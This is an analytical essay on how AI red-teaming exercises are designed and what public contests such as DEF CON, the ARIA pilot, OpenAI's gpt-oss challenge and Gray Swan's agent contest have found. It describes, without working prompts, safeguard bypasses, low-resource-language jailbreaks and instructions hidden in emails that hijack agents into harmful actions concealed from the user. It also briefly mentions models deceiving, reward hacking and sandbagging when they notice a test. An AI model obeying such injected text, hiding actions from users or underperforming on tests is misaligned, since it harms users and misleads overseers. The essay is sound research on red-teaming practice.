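The comparison has serious weaknesses, some of which Weidinger and colleagues point out. It relies on existing datasets from different models. Google DeepMind paid testers for their time and encouraged 10 to 15 turns per conversation, whereas most of Anthropic's conversations lasted one to four turns, so testers may have behaved differently for reasons unrelated to the brief. The map also shows the subjects of conversations, not the methods of misuse. Two conversations about fraud could appear close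 together even if one used a well-known trick and the other used one that no bank had ever seen.

Personal knowledge seems to have made little difference under these instructions. Testers who belonged to the group they had to target were not significantly more successful than testers who didn't, although people from that group were more likely to judge a conversation to be hate speech (50% versus 41%). The instructions already fixed the harm and the target, which may have left testers little chance to use what they knew. Weidinger and colleagues expect specialists to have a similar problem and suggest that they treat the settings as a starting point.

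Neither company randomly assigned testers to work with or without a brief. Google DeepMind randomised the content of its instructions, but every tester received instructions. The two exercises therefore can't isolate the effect of briefing testers.

In an engineering design study, *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave designers a problem and showed some of them a sample solution. Those who saw the sample copied more of its features, including its flaws. One task was to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw. The sample had a straw, and people still put straws in their designs. The result suggests that organisers should worry about examples as well as instructions, although finding ways to misuse a chatbot is different from designing a cup, and an attacker's trick may be easier to vary than a physical object. Anthropic's list of example topics may have narrowed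 the search even though nobody had to follow it.

### Unbriefed first, briefed afterwards

An organiser can avoid part of the dilemma by running an open-ended search first, then one based on a list of known attack types. The open-ended search has to come first because testers can't forget what they have been told. Ganguli and colleagues thought it might be worth combining the two approaches. Microsoft combined them when it tested GPT-4, letting the first group explore freely and giving the second group a list.

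Before the first stage, the organisers write down every harm and misuse route they can think of and lock the list away. They tell the testers what the system can do, how to use it, how to report findings and what conduct is forbidden, but not which harms worry them. Testers still need a warning that they may see upsetting material, like the one Anthropic's crowdworkers received. Testers write down each idea before trying it, so that a good idea isn't lost if it fails for a trivial reason, such as a clumsy prompt.

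The organisers then compare the ideas with their list. Suppose the school had listed 20 ways to abuse its homework assistant. If unbriefed testers come up with 15 of these and only one other, the list looks reasonably complete, at least for people like them. If they come up with three of the 20 and nine others, the school has been worrying about the wrong things, or at least about different things from the testers. Any workable form of abuse that isn't on the list is good evidence of a gap, because the brief cannot have suggested it.

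In the second stage, the testers get the list, the scenarios and the details of the safeguards. They can then check whether the known routes work, how far each one leads and which safeguards fail. They may also find new routes, as Microsoft's second group did, by combining listed items or noticing what the list leaves out. But these new routes are weaker evidence of what someone without this information would have thought of.

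This design can't measure whether the brief itself helped, because the testers might do better in the second stage just from practice. Splitting them at random would solve this. After 40 testers have spent a week without a brief, 20 could receive it while the other 20 carry on as before, and the organisers could count the new routes each half finds in the second week. Ideally, whoever judges the reports wouldn't know which half each one came from. The extra cost would be small for a company already paying 40 people, and the result would help settle an argument that now relies largely on analogy.

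### The version of the model

Testers can only report on the system they are given, which may differ a good deal from the one the public gets. Ahmad and colleagues set out four levels of access.

| What testers get | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do | Hard to use, and may understate its abilities |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Testing refusals and the abilities that later training adds | Safety differs from that of the final product |
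| Unreleased model with safeguards in the model and around it | Testing some of the outer defences | May lack monitoring and enforcement |
| Released product | Testing all the defences, and links to other tools | Users already have it |

Testers looking for new misuse routes usually do best with a capable model whose safeguards are off. They can then follow an idea to the end and judge whether the model's help is any good. With safeguards on, a refusal ends the attempt before they learn what help the model could have given. Ahmad and colleagues agree that early access without safeguards can suit an open-ended search for novel risks, but warn that the findings may be obsolete by release. The obvious compromise is to search with the safeguards off and then try the worst routes with them on, because a developer needs to know both whether a route exists and whether an ordinary user could take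 it.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that when a released product refuses a request, outside testers often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined or the interface cut off the answer. The company may also change the model partway through the work, and Longpre and colleagues report that researchers often need a version that stays the same.

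### Tools, hours and logs

The bottom row of the STAR table shows that users flagged many conversations about software and images, while the three red-teaming exercises contained almost none. Weidinger and colleagues think this may be partly because their testers could not upload documents. Similarly, testers who get only a chat window won't find misuse routes that depend on the model taking actions, such as browsing the web or spending money.

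The interface affects how people test a model, even when the model's abilities are the same. API access lets testers send thousands of variations of a prompt, but only if they can write a script, so people who can't program would do better with a chat window. Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat window like ChatGPT's encourages exploration, whereas a data-labelling form steers people towards set tasks.

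In the exercises that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined, crowdsourced testers typically had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the expert efforts continued for six or seven months before release. The paper suggests that organisers consider whether testers' resources match those of a real adversary. By that standard, an hour is too short to test for almost any serious crime, since someone planning to defraud an employer, for example, could spend every evening for a year thinking about it.

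Organisers also have to decide how much to record. A full log includes failed and abandoned ideas as well as successful attacks, and it shows what nobody tried. Anthropic noticed the absence of attacks on its models' coding ability only because it had kept all the conversations. But testers who know that somebody is reading may hold back their nastiest ideas, which are the ones the organiser hired them to find. Logging testers under code names, and promising that nobody will use the logs to judge their character, would probably help.

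### Legal protection for the uninvited

People who test a released product on their own initiative have the most open-ended brief, since nobody has given them instructions. But they have usually agreed to terms of service that forbid much of what they want to do. Longpre and colleagues, who were researchers in this field themselves, reported in March 2024 that to their knowledge OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating it for plagiarism. Without refunds, such suspensions can soon cost hundreds of dollars.

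Under one proposal, AI companies would make two promises to outside testers. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith, particularly under American laws against hacking and circumventing copyright protection. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would also try not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. In return, testers would have to respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company can only waive its own claims, so testers could still face prosecution if they made a model produce something illegal.

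Longpre et al. are most convincing on how fear affects what researchers choose to study. They report, from informal discussions with colleagues, that researchers may turn to milder problems because they don't know how companies will react, and that many wait to see what others get away with and then copy it. This should worry anyone hoping to find new misuse routes, because it discourages the people who would try something unusual. The evidence is anecdotal, and they acknowledge that it leaves out researchers who were too frightened to start.

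The natural objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer for the legal promise, since it protects conduct rather than a type of person, and anyone who relied on it would have to justify his actions afterwards. The technical promise is harder to defend for the gravest harms, because a later inquiry can't take back information someone has already got from a model. Longpre and colleagues recognise that companies would need a way to tell researchers from attackers, and suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could vet applicants and take responsibility for any misuse. That would work for people with institutions behind them, but would do little for the bus driver.

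At the time, several companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered conventional security research, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adopted part of the idea. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. But this promise covers evaluators to whom the company has given access, so uninvited researchers are protected only if they apply for access and receive it.

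### Do developers promise to look for the unknown?

A developer can run open-ended tests for one model and drop them for the next. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* to find out what the companies have committed to. These frameworks are published policies on how a company will manage catastrophic risks. The raters work for SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework.

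One of their criteria is whether a company commits to searching for unknown risks. To score well, the company has to promise in its framework that it will run a dedicated process, before release, to find new kinds of harm or new routes to known ones. It should also describe the testers' expertise, time, resources and access, and explain why these are adequate. Each score runs from 0% to 100%.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0%, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon scored 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7% each, for only brief mentions. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks".

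The criterion has little effect on the overall ratings. Risk identification makes up 25% of the total, and the search for unknown risks makes up 20% of that, or 5% of the total. Internal searches count for 70% of this 5% and third-party searches for 30%, so a company with a perfect commitment to outside open-ended testing would gain only 1.5 percentage points overall. Anthropic had the highest overall rating, 34%, despite scoring zero on this criterion.

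A company that scored 0% may still look for unlisted risks, because Stelling and colleagues rated only the frameworks. They mention that Anthropic's 2022 exercise earned no credit because it might have been a discontinued experiment. OpenAI also scored 0%, although it describes open-ended testing in its white paper. Anthropic has replaced the version of its framework that they rated. The scores do show that these companies could have stopped looking for unlisted risks without breaking a promise in their frameworks.

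Developers may have a reason to say little about unknown risks. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a company that makes no commitment about unknown risks can't be fined for breaking one. It is also hard to say when a search for unknown risks has been thorough enough, although a company could safely commit to a set number of testers and hours.

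Meta scored much higher on a related criterion, with 63% for monitoring new risks after release. Monitoring real users is valuable and may be the only way to catch some kinds of misuse, but by the time it happens, the people a developer hoped to stop also have the model.

The European Code goes further than most of these frameworks. Companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and it requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Its section on model evaluations directs them to include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties. However, the stated purpose of this testing is to better understand a systemic risk, which in practice will often be one the company has already identified. A signatory could probably comply by letting specialists test freely within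 biology and cybersecurity, without ever giving the model to testers who hadn't seen the list of identified risks.

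## What outside exercises have found

Since 2023, thousands of people have attacked AI systems in public contests and government pilots. They have found many bypasses, but the best-documented results include no clear example of a new misuse route or a new kind of harm. In most cases the organisers had already chosen the harms to test for, so testers had little reason to look for others.

| Exercise | People | Most novel type of finding on record |
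|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | Bypasses |
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | Bypasses, and a risky use that the model's documentation had not ruled out |
| Adversarial Nibbler | Open to the public | Innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images |
| ARIA pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 | Bypasses on harmless practice tasks |
| CAMLIS, October 2024 | At most 30 | Bypasses |
| gpt-oss-20b challenge, August 2025 | Over 5,900 | Bypasses and model misbehaviour |
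| Gray Swan agent contest, late 2025 | 464 | Bypasses |

### DEF CON in 2023 and 2024

At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, visitors could use a laptop to try to make a chatbot misbehave. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, a press release from the organisers, lists models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and the winners got a graphics card. If each person took part once, they averaged about 74 messages, or one every 41 seconds.

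The White House supported the DEF CON 31 red-teaming challenge, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, by White House official Mislove (2023), describes it as the first public assessment of its kind. However, the format was a poor way to identify novel risks. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) describes a quiz-style competition to break the models' guardrails, focused on information integrity, privacy and societal harm. A contestant who thought of a new way to defraud pensioners would presumably have scored nothing unless it fit one of the tasks.

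The contest exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, CyberScoop reported. The organisers' transparency report, published in April 2024, does not claim to settle how common such failures are, or when a chatbot is failing rather than working as intended, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Researchers at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the contest, acknowledged other limits in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), such as the lack of any image, audio or video models. The contest showed that members of the public could bypass the rules of well-known chatbots within an hour.

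The organisers changed the format in 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described that year's event in *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) as less flashy and more procedural. Participants tested OLMo, an openly released language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and replies. They had to find "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer set out in the model's documentation.

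*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day red-teaming exercise in which 495 participants submitted 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and its partners paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The organisers hoped for creative and unexpected results, so they gave little direction beyond a rubric for judging whether a finding was important, well supported and inconsistent with the documentation.

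Although crowds rarely get a brief as open-ended as this, most participants still looked for bypasses. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they showed one instance of a known type of failure instead of a systematic problem. To keep people motivated, it introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts alongside $500 payments for systematic flaws. Participants then produced so many bypasses that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, who specialised in getting past WildGuard, earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid.

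A policy researcher won the prize for the best single submission, and CSET has published his account. He too began with a bypass, but after an organiser explained the difference between a vulnerability and a flaw, he realised that he should be attacking the documentation. He showed that OLMo would readily give legal advice, some of it wrong, and would summarise laws that did not exist. The Allen Institute changed the documentation to rule out this use.

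His finding is the most interesting one from the event, but it isn't a misuse route, because the person harmed would be an honest user who trusted the answer. The harm was also already known. Lawyers had submitted court papers containing cases that a chatbot had made up, and the winner had one of those stories in mind. The Allen Institute knew of the risk too, since other documentation, which the organisers hadn't shown to participants, already said that OLMo was not for legal advice.

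McGregor and colleagues also write that participants found bypasses that the safety programme for OLMo and WildGuard had not accounted for. This is better evidence of novelty, because some of the people making the claim ran that programme. However, while reading the reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard's setting was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer. This made bypasses easier, and many of the reports reflected it directly or indirectly. An employee who checked the configuration could perhaps have found the cause in an afternoon, but the panel noticed it only because outsiders had sent in reports.

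### Innocent prompts for images

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a public competition to find prompts for image generators that look safe but produce unsafe pictures. Participants submitted descriptions of everyday things, such as food and paint, that can look alarming in an image. A filter that checks only the prompt would let these descriptions through because the words are harmless.

How to grade such a finding depends on what the user wants. Someone who chooses harmless words to get a gory picture has found a bypass. If a child asks for a picture of a picnic and gets a gory one, that is an accident, as it was when GPT-4o imitated people's voices. In both cases, any developer would have violent images on its list of harms.

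The competition's organisers argue that private red teams have too few people, and that the automated methods they often add to compensate miss subtle harms. The second point is plausible for this kind of failure, because someone has to look at the picture as well as the words to notice it. The organisers released the annotated prompts as a public benchmark.

### The ARIA pilot

In the autumn of 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) piloted ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Humane Intelligence recruited red teamers for the pilot, and any adult living in the United States could enrol. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled.

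Testers tried to make a television guide reveal plots, a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel planner confidently state falsehoods. NIST (2025) explains that each task stood in for something more serious. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a model should not reveal. Testers could also succeed by getting an application to withhold information that it was allowed to give.

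This is a sensible way to let strangers practise, because a spoiler can't do much damage. But it can't reveal a new misuse route, only a bypass method that might also work where the stakes are higher. NIST did, however, ask red teamers afterwards whether they had produced generally harmful outcomes outside the original scenario, and how. Other organisers could easily add the same question to their forms.

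Even on these simple tasks, people found the results hard to judge. In one set of annotations from the whole pilot, NIST's annotators were asked 741 times whether an application had broken its rules, and 111 times (15%) they couldn't tell.

### The unpublished CAMLIS report

The pilot's top scorers qualified for a second exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security held in Arlington, Virginia. Four owners of AI models submitted systems, which the testers attacked in two teams. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the targets included Meta's Llama model and a video avatar generator from Synthesia, and that the testers found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards.

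Accounts differ on how many people took part. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, write that the testers came from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot. A participant who blogged about the exercise in *Red Teaming 2* also mentions 30 invitations, but puts the number of people in the pilot at over 500, compared with the organisers' 457. The blogger may have been rounding up, or counting people who signed up without completing enrolment. The Decoder reports that around 40 researchers took part at CAMLIS and that company representatives were present, so the 40 may include people who weren't testing. The organisers' figures, 457 people in the pilot and at most 30 testers, are probably the best ones to use.

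The meaning of "new" is less clear. Testers had to get the systems to produce bad outputs in six categories, which the organisers had taken from NIST's framework of generative AI risks, so they were unlikely to report a new kind of harm. The Decoder describes the 139 findings as methods for circumventing safeguards.

One of The Decoder's examples is that Llama gave out information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages other than English. Terrorism is a well-known harm, and *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, a 2023 paper that McGregor and colleagues cite, had already described the general weakness. Llama's failure in these particular languages may have been new. If the other findings are similar, "new" probably meant that the testers had not seen a record of that failure in that system. Kennedy and colleagues do not mention the number 139 or explain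 how anyone checked whether the findings were new.

The testers' full report might answer this, but it was never published. The same blogger confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), notes that it was January 2025 at the time and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on what insiders told a reporter. The companies at the event presumably learned about their own systems' weaknesses, but without the report, other developers cannot check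 their models for the same ones.

### OpenAI's contest for novel problems

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a language model that anyone can download and run on an ordinary laptop, and offered $500,000 in prizes for finding problems with it. The judging criteria included severity, breadth, reproducibility and, unusually, novelty (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Contestants had three weeks and could submit up to five issues. They could also examine the model's inner workings, which people testing models on laptops at a conference could not do.

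More than 600 teams and 5,900 people took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a German research centre. That is almost ten people per team, so many of the 5,900 probably registered but never submitted anything.

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Jen Weedon (2025), who has led red-teaming at technology companies, complained that the contest asked for new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones were already known. This matters because, without a list, a contestant can waste a week on something OpenAI found months ago, and judges presumably fall back on what they happen to know. The judges came from several AI companies, including OpenAI, so a high score for novelty showed at least that some insiders hadn't seen the problem before,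 but not that they would have missed it if they had spent three weeks looking.

Most of the suggested topics concerned the model's own behaviour, including deception, hidden goals and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. A model that lies to its user is a serious problem, but it isn't a case of misuse. Weedon points out that the contest put little emphasis on more familiar harms, such as misinformation.

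The successful entries were closer to misuse than the competition's topics suggest. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the closing workshop, where he and other prize winners and honourable mentions presented their work. His favourite project, by Charles Ye and a teammate, was a bypass that exploited how the model reasons about its own rules. They measured activity inside the model to explain why the bypass worked, and it also worked on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Durner's own entry covered further bypasses, leaks of material the model had been given, and sandbagging, in which a model performs worse because it has noticed a test. The team that MCML celebrated found ways around safeguards that rely on the model's reasoning.

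These entries are a small sample, but they suggest that asking for novelty changes what people submit. Ye's team found a cause that applies to more than one model, which is far more useful to a developer than another prompt that happens to work. It may well be the most original discovery in any of the contests covered here. But it is still a bypass, because it shows how to get forbidden help from a model without identifying any new harm someone could do with that help.

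### Hijacking agents

The largest body of published data comes from a contest that the testing company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with support from AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in emails, web pages or code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no sign of this in its reply.

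Contestants broke every model. About 3% of their attempts succeeded (8,648 in all), ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks work in real life, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, which real attackers usually can't, and the organisers had asked for some vendors' extra filters to be switched off.

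Gray Swan and its partners wrote all 41 scenarios and specified the harmful action in each. In one, the attacker wants an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it and loses money. Contestants only had to find wording that made the agent carry out the specified action, so by design their successes were ways to bypass safeguards, not new kinds of misuse.

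Many of these bypasses weren't very new. Two of the three most successful strategies were forms of social engineering that researchers had widely discussed long before the contest. But the contest also produced five families of attack that worked on several models and in several scenarios with only small changes. The largest family succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five families, including the largest, each came from a single contestant.

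Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the two government institutes the full data. It published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on an openly available model but on none of the closed ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the American institute, CAISI, argues that contests like this measure how well defences hold up against people who adapt, which a fixed set of tests cannot do. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a larger public bounty for hijacking agents in real products.

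Anthropic has had outsiders attack its classifiers, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of its models. Dziemian and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 paper on this work, whose title mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming, as evidence that people continue to get past new defences. The work was about universal bypasses, so a successful attack would also fall in the lowest grade of novelty.

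### Would insiders have missed it?

Outsiders found a lot in these exercises, but that doesn't show that developers need them. Insiders might have found the same things with the same model and a similar amount of time, and none of the published accounts includes a comparison that would test this.

In Gray Swan's competition, contestants beat the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, on 0.5% of attempts. If a few Anthropic employees had made 1,000 independent attempts, and had been no better than the average contestant, the chance of at least one success would have been over 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). The outsiders' success is therefore almost no evidence about whether insiders could have broken the model too.

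The continued popularity of these contests with developers isn't good evidence either, because a developer might buy cheap attacks from outsiders even if its own staff could have written every one. Anthropic proposed the Gray Swan contest, so it must have expected to gain something from it, but $40,000 for 271,588 attempts comes to about 15 cents each, not counting the cost of running the event.

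In the one case where the record shows what insiders already knew, the outsider did not discover an unknown risk. The winner at DEF CON in 2024 persuaded the panel to rule out legal advice, but the Allen Institute had already ruled it out elsewhere. A spectator would have wrongly concluded that it took an outsider to see the problem. The winner did show how easily the model gave such advice and that the document people were actually reading did not mention it.

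The comparison can also favour insiders, as it did when Anthropic's staff found a type of attack that its crowdworkers had missed.

Developers could fill much of this gap without running another contest. Those that took part in Gray Swan's contest have the successful attacks on their own models and presumably keep records of their internal testing, so they could count how many of the attacks their staff had already found and publish the percentage. Before the next contest, they could also have their own red team spend a week on the same scenarios, and have judges grade both sets of attacks without knowing where each came from.

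### Scale and diversity

One of organisers' two main replies to this objection is that a large crowd will find things a small team won't, however good the team is. OpenAI made this case for its gpt-oss contest, arguing that subtle problems call for "thousands of independent minds" (quoted in Weedon).

Gray Swan's results support this to some extent. Four of the five families of attack each came from a single contestant out of 464. A random group of ten contestants would have about an 8% chance of including at least one of those four. A company's red team isn't a random sample, and ten professionals might do better than ten average contestants, but inviting a lot of people helps when a discovery depends on one unusual person.

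However, these exercises have fewer independent contributors than participants. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small group of skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results, as did about 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers. They also note that contestants may have converged on similar attacks because they all knew the same tricks. A large group whose members read the same forums may therefore produce fewer ideas than a much smaller group with more varied sources.

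Another argument for using outsiders is that they are more varied. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams tend to be too alike, know too much about the system, and prefer their own categories of harm to those that users might come up with. A public exercise can draw on a whole country. The blogger who went to CAMLIS has a doctorate in the humanities, and thought it a real shift that developers now had to worry about someone with that background breaking their models.

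This argument would be stronger if organisers had let their varied testers draw on their different experience. At CAMLIS they recruited from the whole country, kept the people who had scored best at one kind of contest, and had them work through six categories from a government framework from NIST. If one objection to in-house testing is that staff choose the categories, using NIST's instead does not answer it, because the categories are still set in advance. At DEF CON in 2024 the brief was open, but McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel could judge every report partly because hackers have such similar experience.

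Some organisers value public exercises for reasons other than discovery. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* concludes that the events also teach people how to live with AI models and their failures. That is a good reason to hold one, but it doesn't give a developer reason to expect new findings.

The case for diversity is strongest for languages and local knowledge. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had people from nine countries test models for bias in nine languages. Even without a comparison group, it is clear that a team with no Thai speaker would do badly at finding insults in Thai. At the 2024 DEF CON event, the policy researcher's first successful submission used languages other than English. On the second day the organisers required all submissions to be in English because the panel had trouble grading the others. The panel would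 also have struggled to find the same problems itself.

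## Whether newcomers find what specialists miss

The usual argument for newcomers is that they are useful because of what they don't know. This differs from the argument for using, say, a Thai speaker, who can find insults in Thai because she knows something that a developer's staff don't. Specialists in a field have mostly read the same books and studied the same past attacks, and they tend to agree about which ideas are a waste of time. If they are wrong about one of those ideas, they all share the mistake, and hiring another specialist won't help.

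Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, develop this argument for scientific research. They say that solving a problem requires a way of representing it and a method of searching for the answer, and that a problem may be hard only because of how people represent it. They borrow an example from mathematics. A circle is easy to describe with a distance and an angle but awkward with horizontal and vertical coordinates, while the reverse is true of a rectangle. A class taught only one system would find one of the shapes needlessly difficult, but outsiders may know the other system. Sociologists of science have called this advantage "focused naïveté", a useful ignorance of what a field takes for granted.

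Jeppesen and Lakhani add that an outsider's perspective has to be relevant as well as different, a condition that people who praise outside perspectives often leave out. A different perspective usually doesn't help solve the problem. Any particular outsider will therefore probably fail, and the argument for using outsiders holds only if an organiser invites many of them.

### Five teachers and forty parents

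Suppose the school's homework assistant can be abused in one way that is not on the school's list. Five experienced teachers look for it. They have all spent years catching the same sorts of cheats, so they all try the same idea, which has a 30% chance of leading them to it. The group's chance is therefore also 30%, the same as one teacher's alone.

Forty parents who have never taught then try. Each has only a 1% chance of finding the route, but they take different approaches, and one parent's failure doesn't change the next parent's chances. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. As a group they do slightly better than the teachers, although each parent is thirty times less likely to succeed than a teacher.

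If each parent's chance is 0.1% instead, the forty parents together have a 4% chance, and the school would need 357 parents to match the teachers. Forty parents would match the teachers if each had a chance of about 0.9%. Nobody has measured the individual chance for real misuse routes, and it could easily be above or below 0.9%.

| Who looks for the route | Chance that someone finds it |
|---|---|
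| Five teachers, all with the same idea | 30% |
| Five teachers with five unrelated ideas, each as good | 83% |
| Four teachers with the same idea, one with an unrelated idea that has a 10% chance | 37% |
| Forty parents, 1% each, all independent | 33% |
| Forty parents with only five different ideas between them, 1% per idea | 5% |
| Forty parents, 0.1% each, all independent | 4% |
| Five teachers with the same idea, plus forty independent parents at 1% | 53% |
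| Five teachers with the same idea, plus forty independent parents at 0.1% | 33% |

The result also depends on the parents being independent, but newcomers may share assumptions too, because they have watched the same films about hackers and read the same news stories about chatbots. If the forty parents have only five ideas between them, most of their advantage disappears. Gray Swan's contestants may have had the same problem.

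Somebody also has to recognise a good idea. A parent might find the route without realising that it matters, or describe it so badly that the school discards the report. If half of all discoveries are lost in these ways, each parent's effective chance falls to 0.5% and the group's to 18%.

Finally, the example underrates the specialists, because it assumes that they all have the same idea. A school could easily fix this by having one teacher drop the favourite idea and try something unrelated, as in the third row of the table. Even if the new idea is much worse, the group's chance rises by seven percentage points, whereas adding forty parents at 0.1% each raises it by less than three. Before recruiting a crowd, an organiser could check for duplication with little effort by having its specialists write down their ideas separately and counting how many are the same. If there is little overlap,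 the main argument for newcomers is weak, but five people producing the same idea would be worrying.

### Outsiders who win science contests

The best evidence that outsiders can solve problems insiders can't comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems and anyone can compete for a cash prize, on average just under $30,000. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from 26 companies. The companies' own scientists had tried and failed to solve most of them, sometimes for years. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166, or 30%. None of the public red-teaming exercises provides comparable evidence.

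To find out which outsiders won, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own field, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each step away raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%. That effect is small, and the evidence for it isn't strong, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11) when people who had worked in teams were left out. Being a woman had a much larger effect, raising the probability of winning by 23.4%. Jeppesen and Lakhani interpret this as a benefit of exclusion, since women in science are more often outside the establishment and so less attached to its habits of thought. But only seven of the winners in the sample were women, and Jeppesen and Lakhani also suggest that women may enter only when they are surer of their answer.

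These outsiders were highly educated. About 65% of the respondents had doctorates, and another 19% had other advanced degrees. Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had based their solutions at least partly on ones that they or others had already developed. People who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better, which suggests that it helped to be a specialist in a field other than the problem's own. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a chemical engineering problem that a company couldn't solve until a physicist applied his knowledge of electromagnetism.

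The study suggests that red-teaming developers should look for experts in other fields whose skills are relevant. A developer worried about propaganda might invite an advertising executive or a divorce lawyer, who know a good deal about changing people's minds, before inviting people at random. The study gives very little reason to expect much from people with no relevant skill.

Even this lesson transfers only partly. InnoCentive's staff helped each company write a two- or three-page statement of the problem and how it would judge solutions, and Jeppesen and Lakhani regard a clear problem and a clear test of success as essential for such contests. Testers have both when they look for a universal bypass and neither when they look for a misuse route that nobody has listed. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders would help find bypasses, which red-teaming contests already collect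 in bulk, than that they would find new kinds of misuse. It also can't show how outsiders would do on a problem that insiders had not yet tried, because companies posted problems their own scientists had failed to solve.

### New entrants to bug bounties

Software companies have more experience than AI developers of paying outsiders to find flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) analyses 35 bug bounty programmes. A researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly, so each researcher finds a limited number there, and programmes that attract more researchers uncover more bugs. Researchers have good reason to switch to new programmes, where the easy bugs have not yet been found.

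This finding supports rotating testers rather than recruiting people new to the field. The entrants are new only to the programme. They are security researchers, and many have already found bugs elsewhere. A virologist who has tested four successive models for the same company has probably used up most of her ideas, and a different virologist may find more than she would in a fifth campaign. This counts against relying on a standing list of trusted testers, unless the developer keeps adding names to it.

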